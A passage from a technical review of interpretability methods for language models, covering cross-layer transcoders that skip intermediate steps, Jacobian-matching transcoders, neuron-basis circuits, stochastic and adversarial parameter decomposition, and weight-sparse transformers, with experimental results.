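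The tanh in the penalty widens the gap between extending a latent to another layer and adding a new latent. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. With the constant $c$ set to 1, its penalty is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the penalty rises to $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$. The second layer adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a new latent writing to that layer would add 0.76. Training therefore favours the early latent whenever it can predict what the later layer will write.

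A deep network can often compute with a few neurons what a shallow one needs a huge lookup table to compute. If the toy network joined ten XORs instead of two, it would need 21 neurons, while a one-step shortcut would need a latent for each of the 1,024 true cases. Only one of those latents is active at a time, and the penalty applies to active latents, so the shortcut incurs little penalty as long as its latents fit in the dictionary. With thirty XORs, it would need over a billion latents. The dictionary needs entries only for combinations that occur in its training text, which makes shortcuts easiest for common phrases and passages that appear many times.

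### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence there is less direct. The group first trained a CLT and a set of separate transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active. They trained the separate transcoders jointly too, so the main difference was whether latents could write to later layers. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number was about the same across layers in the separate transcoders.

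For Gemma 2 2B, they compared an existing CLT with the Gemma Scope transcoders. They built attribution graphs for 60 prompts and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token. With separate transcoders, the contributions came fairly evenly from all layers. With the CLT, nearly all of them came from latents in the first two layers. Different teams had trained these dictionaries in different ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

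Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that works as intended could also produce them, because representing a persistent feature only once also moves latents and contributions towards the early layers. Distinguishing persistence from skipping requires looking at what happens in the layers in between.

The group did this for the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The two kinds of transcoder gave quite different accounts of why:

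- **Separate transcoders:** One group of late latents promotes words like "sell", "sold" and "sale". Another promotes present-tense verbs, and takes its input partly from the verbs earlier in the list. Together they pick out "sell". On this account, the model uses its general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.
- **CLT:** A latent that promotes "sell" and a latent for the commas in this particular list get most of their input directly from the first two layers. Those early latents identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. On this account, the model looks up a memorised text.

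The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense latents in the CLT, so they tested whether these latents stood for something real. The latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Reversing them, at 0.7 times their normal strength, made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model can't have memorised.

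This is good evidence that the direction matters to the original model on text other than the MIT License, and that the CLT leaves out something useful. It does not show that the model relies on that direction to complete the memorised text, because adding a strong enough vector can change an output that normally depends on something else. The group also acknowledges that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the separate transcoders wrong.

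### Does a skipped step matter?

A commenter on the group's post asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The simplified shortcut fails this test. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but all four shortcut latents are off, so the shortcut gives $i = 0$.

The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a description of how one works would still be wrong about the other.

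The appropriate standard depends on the use. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can ignore a difference that never affects the output, but editing the model, or finding out whether it really does a calculation it writes down, requires the right steps. Interventions make the disagreement between the standards smaller than it looks, because erasing an intermediate value gives the next layer an unfamiliar input, and the CLT in the toy example makes the wrong prediction for that input.

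Another reader argued that a one-layer circuit might be good enough for such a simple task, and that the licence example showed only that one CLT had missed one latent. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, not to reconstruct its outputs perfectly. Lange also said that the training loss encourages omissions like the one in the licence example, and that the group was working on more examples. The toy model establishes that this incentive exists, but one example cannot show how often it causes serious mistakes in language models.

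The group's preferred remedy was to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors for each layer, so that writing to nine layers is penalised nine times as much as writing to one. Hansen, another commenter, had already tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

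The tanh may be part of the reason. In the example above, adding the lengths would raise the penalty for two layers from 0.89 to $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. The second layer would then add 0.20 to the penalty, still far less than a new latent would. A stricter option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a limit of five, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Latents could still take shortcuts within those five layers. The group had not tested the idea.

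### Sharing one budget across layers

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a different way to distribute active latents across layers. A Top-k CLT normally allows the same number in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank the latents of all layers together, by activation multiplied by the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, and keep the highest.

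The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The Top-k designs allowed 360 active latents per token. The replacement score in the table is the share of influence on the predicted token that starts at the prompt's tokens and never passes through an error node.

| Design | Active latents | Variance lost | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
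| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top-k, ten latents in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The gain over ordinary Top-k is small, though it is larger in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. The JumpReLU version may be a weak comparison, because 41% of its latents had died. A fixed budget also allowed the group to process only the active latents when computing the output, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast as in their baseline.

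Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active latents. Layer 3 received 13.8, even though the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange's group, that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The ranking may strengthen this incentive, because a latent that writes to more layers has a longer joined vector and so ranks higher.

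They did not test whether the circuits keep the network's intermediate steps. Neither graph score measures this, since the CLT in the XOR network would score 1 on both without keeping those steps. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs activations better with a given number of latents, but its effect on faithfulness is unknown.

### One layer can be unfaithful too

Separate transcoders kept the middle step in the XOR network because each transcoder has to predict the output of a single layer. Olah agrees that this greatly limits how far a transcoder can depart from the original network, but found that it can still go wrong within the layer.

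Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder can now handle it with one active latent instead of three. The effect grew with the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

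Suppose the new latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and the ordinary latents stay inactive near $p$. At $p$, the transcoder's output is correct. If $x_2$ drops to 0.5, the original layer outputs $(1, 0.5, 1)$ in the first three places, but the transcoder outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. In the transcoder, each of these outputs depends on all three inputs.

The fault therefore shows up in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with a random vector $v$ so that nobody has to compute the whole table:

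$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2 .$$

This removed the memorised latent, although the ordinary latents for the first three inputs were slightly mixed. Olah calls the work very preliminary and lists two difficulties. A transcoder might match the derivatives using latents that have large weights but are barely active. A network in superposition also has many small derivatives that are only interference, so a perfect match would copy the interference too.

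Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison in a real model, Gemma 3. They found that in the late layers, transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian less well than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

### Checking against known parts

A language model with a known mechanism makes a better test than a toy layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examines the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien originally studied this circuit and found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

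Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 latents, whose outputs matched the model's on 59% of tokens. The graph for this prompt included many relevant latents, but they worked differently from the neurons. The latent with the strongest effect on "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30.

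Many such latents might add up to the same comparison that the neurons make. The two studies also chose their parts differently, since Goodfire selected latents from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. The result shows that a CLT can find the right topic and roughly the right path while dividing the computation differently from the neurons.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina removed most of this ambiguity in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) by training a language model whose true parts are known. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output at each token. That output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of description that dictionaries try to recover.

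The neurons are also easy to interpret. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict which texts activate it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95% of the probability of the right next word, and the median was 12 neurons.

The group then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. For each true neuron, they found the latent whose output vector was most similar:

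| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's output | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. The transcoder did better despite its harder task. Its advantage remained with four or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. These checks matter because at eight latents the transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates, which might otherwise explain its success.

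This is the clearest evidence so far that learning a computation recovers a network's parts better than reconstructing its results does. But even with a perfect solution available and an error of only 1%, the transcoder's latents were still some way from the true vectors on average. In an ordinary network, where no perfect sparse solution may exist, a small error is even weaker evidence that the parts are right.

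The test covers one small layer at a time, so it does not show whether a CLT would skip steps between layers. The same model could help test this, because its neurons are known at every layer. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons lead from individual words, through the character's hunger, to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues did not train a CLT on the model, but doing so would show whether the CLT reproduces the middle steps or whether its first-layer latents write "eat" directly.

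## Would other kinds of parts fit together better?

A dictionary only approximates the network it describes, so its latents always fail to reproduce some of the network's activity. Some researchers therefore use the network's own neurons as parts, or split up its weights. Others train new networks that are easier to split into parts. We can test all these approaches by checking whether putting the parts back together gives the original network.

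### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons pass this test trivially, because an MLP block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus any fixed bias. Researchers gave up on neurons partly because many are polysemantic and partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far larger than circuits made of latents.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. Nothing makes those entries natural units, whereas each activation inside the block passes through the nonlinear function separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from these activations needed about a hundredth as many nodes as circuits made from the output entries.

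The group also improved how it chose the neurons by replacing integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, with a method called RelP, which takes one. RelP freezes the normalisation scale, the attention weights and part of each neuron's activation function. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied together, because otherwise the credits would add up to too much. For example, the gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, and multiplying that by $x$ gives $2x^2$, twice the right total. These shortcuts affect only the choice of neurons. The group tested the resulting circuits in the original model, where the normalisation scale responds as usual.

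They used the subject-verb agreement tasks and the faithfulness score from Marks and colleagues, choosing neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and testing them on 40 others. They also replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and measured how much performance the rest of the model retained. They call this score completeness, but it differs from the completeness of an attribution graph, and here 0 is best. The score detects backups missing from the circuit, because if two groups of neurons can each perform the task alone, a circuit containing only one group is perfectly faithful, but removing it doesn't change performance.

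Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many nodes, even though they could include error nodes.

These circuits are called sparse because they have few nodes, but they still have many connections. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the group needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 edges per neuron for a simple grammatical task. The circuits also leave attention intact, so they don't explain which positions the heads attend to.

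Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed groups much like the ones Anthropic had found with a CLT, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state. These clear effects are impressive for parts that researchers had widely considered unreadable, but this explanation leaves out most of the 257 neurons.

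### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for copies of neurons in 13 open transcoders. To do this, they needed a single input direction for each gated neuron, which reads along two. When a neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly the product of its two readings, $g$ and $u$, and

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

Strong positive activations therefore come from inputs along the sum of the two directions, and strong negative ones from inputs along their difference. The researchers treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They counted a latent as a copy of a unit if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that unit.

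In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, copies made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. They were active much more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58% of all activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Copies were much less common in early layers.

The copies also matched the MLP's computation better than the other latents did. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's table of derivatives had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The copies alone scored the same, while the other latents scored only 0.05. Two transcoders with 32,000 latents and different random seeds shared about 9,800 latents, of which 7,600 were copies. Two with a million latents shared 22,000, but fewer than half of these were copies.

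The parts a transcoder finds depend partly on how training starts. In Top-k transcoders, many latents that were not copies had barely moved from their random starting directions, so they could hardly match between seeds. Starting the encoder from neuron directions instead raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, only faster, so the loss does not determine which parts a transcoder finds.

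Dictionaries can still find things that neurons do not isolate. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best latent and the best neuron for detecting each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. On a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into latents specifically for red. A neuron's weaker activations are also harder to interpret than its strongest ones.

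Neurons reproduce the MLP's output exactly only if we keep all of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest few in Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction was worse than using the output's average value, so they needed the trained linear correction described earlier. Even so, neurons are now a serious baseline. Anyone who trains a dictionary should show that it finds something neurons don't. Dictionaries seem most likely to do this for rare, specific features and in early layers.

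### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition aims for parts that are less arbitrary than latents but need not be single neurons. If we write all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$, the goal is to find components such that

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c ,$$

with few components needed on any one input and each component as simple as possible. Sharkey's move from dictionaries to weights in 2025 began with this approach.

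The first version, Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. It then ran the network with only the top few components and trained those to reproduce the full network's output. A separate penalty kept the components simple. But each component was as large as the whole network, so memory use grew quickly with the number of components. The method also required a good guess of how many components to use per input, and gradients can be poor estimates of importance.

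Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form $u_c v_c^\top$:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

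A small auxiliary network for each subcomponent predicts its importance $g_c$ on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays on. If its importance is 0, training may remove any fraction of it. The network must still give its original output, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

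The random amounts matter because removing all the parts judged unimportant at once can hide mistakes. Suppose two parts add 2 and −2 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither is unimportant.

The same rule discourages feature splitting. Suppose "French", "legal" and "verse" lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a matrix simply copies any vector in that plane. We could propose three subcomponents, each reading and writing along one feature's direction. On a French text, the French subcomponent alone gives the right output, $(1, 0)$. The other two are supposedly unneeded, but they also respond to "French", and turning them on changes the output to $(1.5, 0)$. The three subcomponents therefore don't add up to the original matrix. Two perpendicular subcomponents do, which is the right result because the matrix treats French like any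 other direction in the plane.

The first experiments used toy networks with known mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then decomposed a two-layer transformer trained on a simple form of induction, in which it finds a marker earlier in a sequence and repeats the token after it. One subcomponent was enough for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's values. The second layer's values needed 11, presumably because they had to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

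Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. After the edit for golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. But two sentences leave most of the network unused, so training could create a new circuit in the unused weights. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time.

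### Looking for the worst combination

Random removals rarely produce the most harmful combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that decompositions trained with random removals could give worse-than-random predictions when an optimiser picked the removals. Their adversarial method, called VPD, therefore includes such an optimiser in training:

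1. An auxiliary network predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every token.
2. An optimiser changes the $r_c$ values to make the output as wrong as possible. It can weaken or remove only what the first step marked as less than fully important.
3. The network runs with the resulting weights.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and predicted importances to bring the output back towards the original, while penalising importance.

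Training also continues to use random removals. Whatever the subcomponents miss goes into a remainder,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

so the parts and the remainder always add up exactly to the original weights. The remainder is the counterpart of a dictionary's error node, but its importance is fixed at zero, so the network has to work without it.

Another penalty discourages subcomponents from being important too often. Without it, one subcomponent could serve two unrelated purposes, for instance by responding to positive inputs in one context and negative inputs in another. A subcomponent needed on half of all tokens incurs a larger penalty than two subcomponents together that are each needed on a quarter.

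### A language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding matrices. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across 24 weight matrices. On average, 205 were important at each token, or about 8.5 per matrix.

This table shows how well the parts recombine. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss matched that of the recombined parts.

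| Parts used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

All the subcomponents together come very close to the original model, but the short description for each token is considerably less accurate. It is also vulnerable to carefully chosen removals. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the removals and 25 after 160 steps. Guessing uniformly among the model's tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8.

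The group then replaced all four MLPs with different kinds of parts. At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders or CLTs, whether the group measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's output, while the transcoders had trained on activations. VPD no longer did better when the group gave the methods matching objectives. It was still more robust than the transcoders when the testing procedure differed from the one used in training. When the group ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder latents in a test where a language model had to find the text that did not belong.

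VPD's clearest advantage was that it was less prone to feature splitting. When the group allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than before). In transcoders and CLTs, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD finds a limited set of parts instead of splitting them further when more subcomponents are allowed, although a stable number doesn't prove that they are the right parts.

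### Attention across several heads

The method splits weight matrices into subcomponents, so it also works on attention, where dictionaries have struggled. Each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which gives 720 possible pairs, far fewer than the 10,000 pairs of latents in the earlier example.

One pair of query and key subcomponents was active on nearly every token and directed attention to recent tokens. It was strongest in one head but also affected others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also paired with a key subcomponent that responded to punctuation and line breaks. That pair directed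 attention to nearby punctuation and line breaks in some heads and to distant ones in others.

A more selective query responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with keys for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", but not very precisely, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These experiments show that one computation can spread over several heads, and they compactly describe where those heads read. They do not establish attention superposition in the strict sense, which requires more computations than heads.

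### When is a circuit too small?

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with all the others switched off, and found that six were enough. Some carried the information that a princess is female, and the rest detected a verb that a pronoun might follow. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 90%.

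When an optimiser could switch other subcomponents back on, fully or partly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The group then searched for a circuit that could withstand such changes and found one with 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 44% in the worst case they found. The original model runs with the other subcomponents on, and some of them promote different words. The six-subcomponent circuit explains how the model could produce "her" but leaves out whatever stops the model from producing something else.

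This is a reason to be cautious about other small circuits, including those made of neurons. Setting the parts outside a circuit to their average values tests only one way of removing those parts. Arora and colleagues' second score adds another test but still leaves many combinations untested.

Requiring a circuit to keep working under every combination of removals can also be too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 of random interference. Their total is typically around 1 or −1, which may be harmless. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the decomposition with one choice of removals across a whole batch of texts, so the removals cannot be tuned to the noise in a single text. They do not know how much robustness is enough, so we can't say how many of the 150 subcomponents belong in the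 explanation.

### What happens to normalisation?

VPD leaves the network's RMSNorm steps in place, so the network recomputes its normalisation scale when training removes some subcomponents. A subcomponent therefore counts as important even if removing it disrupts the output only by changing that scale.

The group's second case study, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, may be an example. Removing all but one of the circuit's attention-output subcomponents in the last layer lowered the probability of the closing bracket only from 55% to 50%. Removing the remaining one destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent helps set the typical size of the activations. One could test whether it works through normalisation by removing it twice, once with the normalisation scale frozen and once with the scale recomputed.

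Recomputing the scale helps identify which parts matter but leaves the dense connections through the scale in place. An optimiser might exploit these connections by removing many small parts that lengthen the residual stream. If so, some of VPD's poor robustness could come from normalisation. Decomposing a GPT-2 without LayerNorm and the matching control from Baroni and colleagues would help measure how much.

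### From parts to edits

If we know what a part reads and writes, we should be able to edit the network directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning could do better. The group compared it with LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights. With 947 examples, LoRA made "o" as likely as the edit did, with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more across the whole dataset. The group had also picked this task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

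Scaling up could be difficult. From the dimensions the group gives, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Researchers need this network to tell which parts matter on a given text, though the original model can run without it.

The description of how subcomponents connect is also incomplete. The group uses attribution graphs, which show the connections for one prompt at a time but do not give the full rule for how one part affects another. Training rewards simple parts and few important parts per token, but it does not directly reward having few connections between parts.

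### Networks built to come apart

Another option is to train the network itself to have sparse connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections whatever the input.

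They then looked for small circuits that the model used for simple tasks in Python code. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished double from single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

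Understanding a circuit also helped the group predict mistakes. One model tracked the depth of nested brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute this average, and longer lists did make the model fail. This is stronger evidence than showing that a circuit reproduces familiar answers. However, the group tested the circuits by averaging out everything else, so the circuits might still fail under a worst-case choice of removals.

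These networks come close to the original goal of connection sparsity, because a missing weight is missing on every input. But normalisation still links parts that have no direct connection. The group also estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the group had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

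Other researchers have made different things sparse. Draye and colleagues removed attention edges from existing models, while Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active at once. Limiting active neurons seems to require a much smaller increase in model size. They estimate that cutting the number from 64 to 8 requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But each neuron can still read from every dimension of the residual stream, so limiting how many are active doesn't limit their connections.

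A weight-sparse network can be studied directly, without a separate approximation, but studying it doesn't explain an existing ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a fixed ordinary one. At each layer, learned maps called *bridges* translated each model's activations into the other's. Training also encouraged correct outputs when a run started in one model and switched to the other. The researchers could then change an interpretable neuron in the sparse model and carry the change across to the ordinary one.

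In their examples, this shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. The results are preliminary. Bridges, like dictionaries, are only approximate, and steering an output doesn't show how the ordinary model normally computes it. A harder test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict an unfamiliar mistake, as with the long lists, and see whether the ordinary model makes it too.
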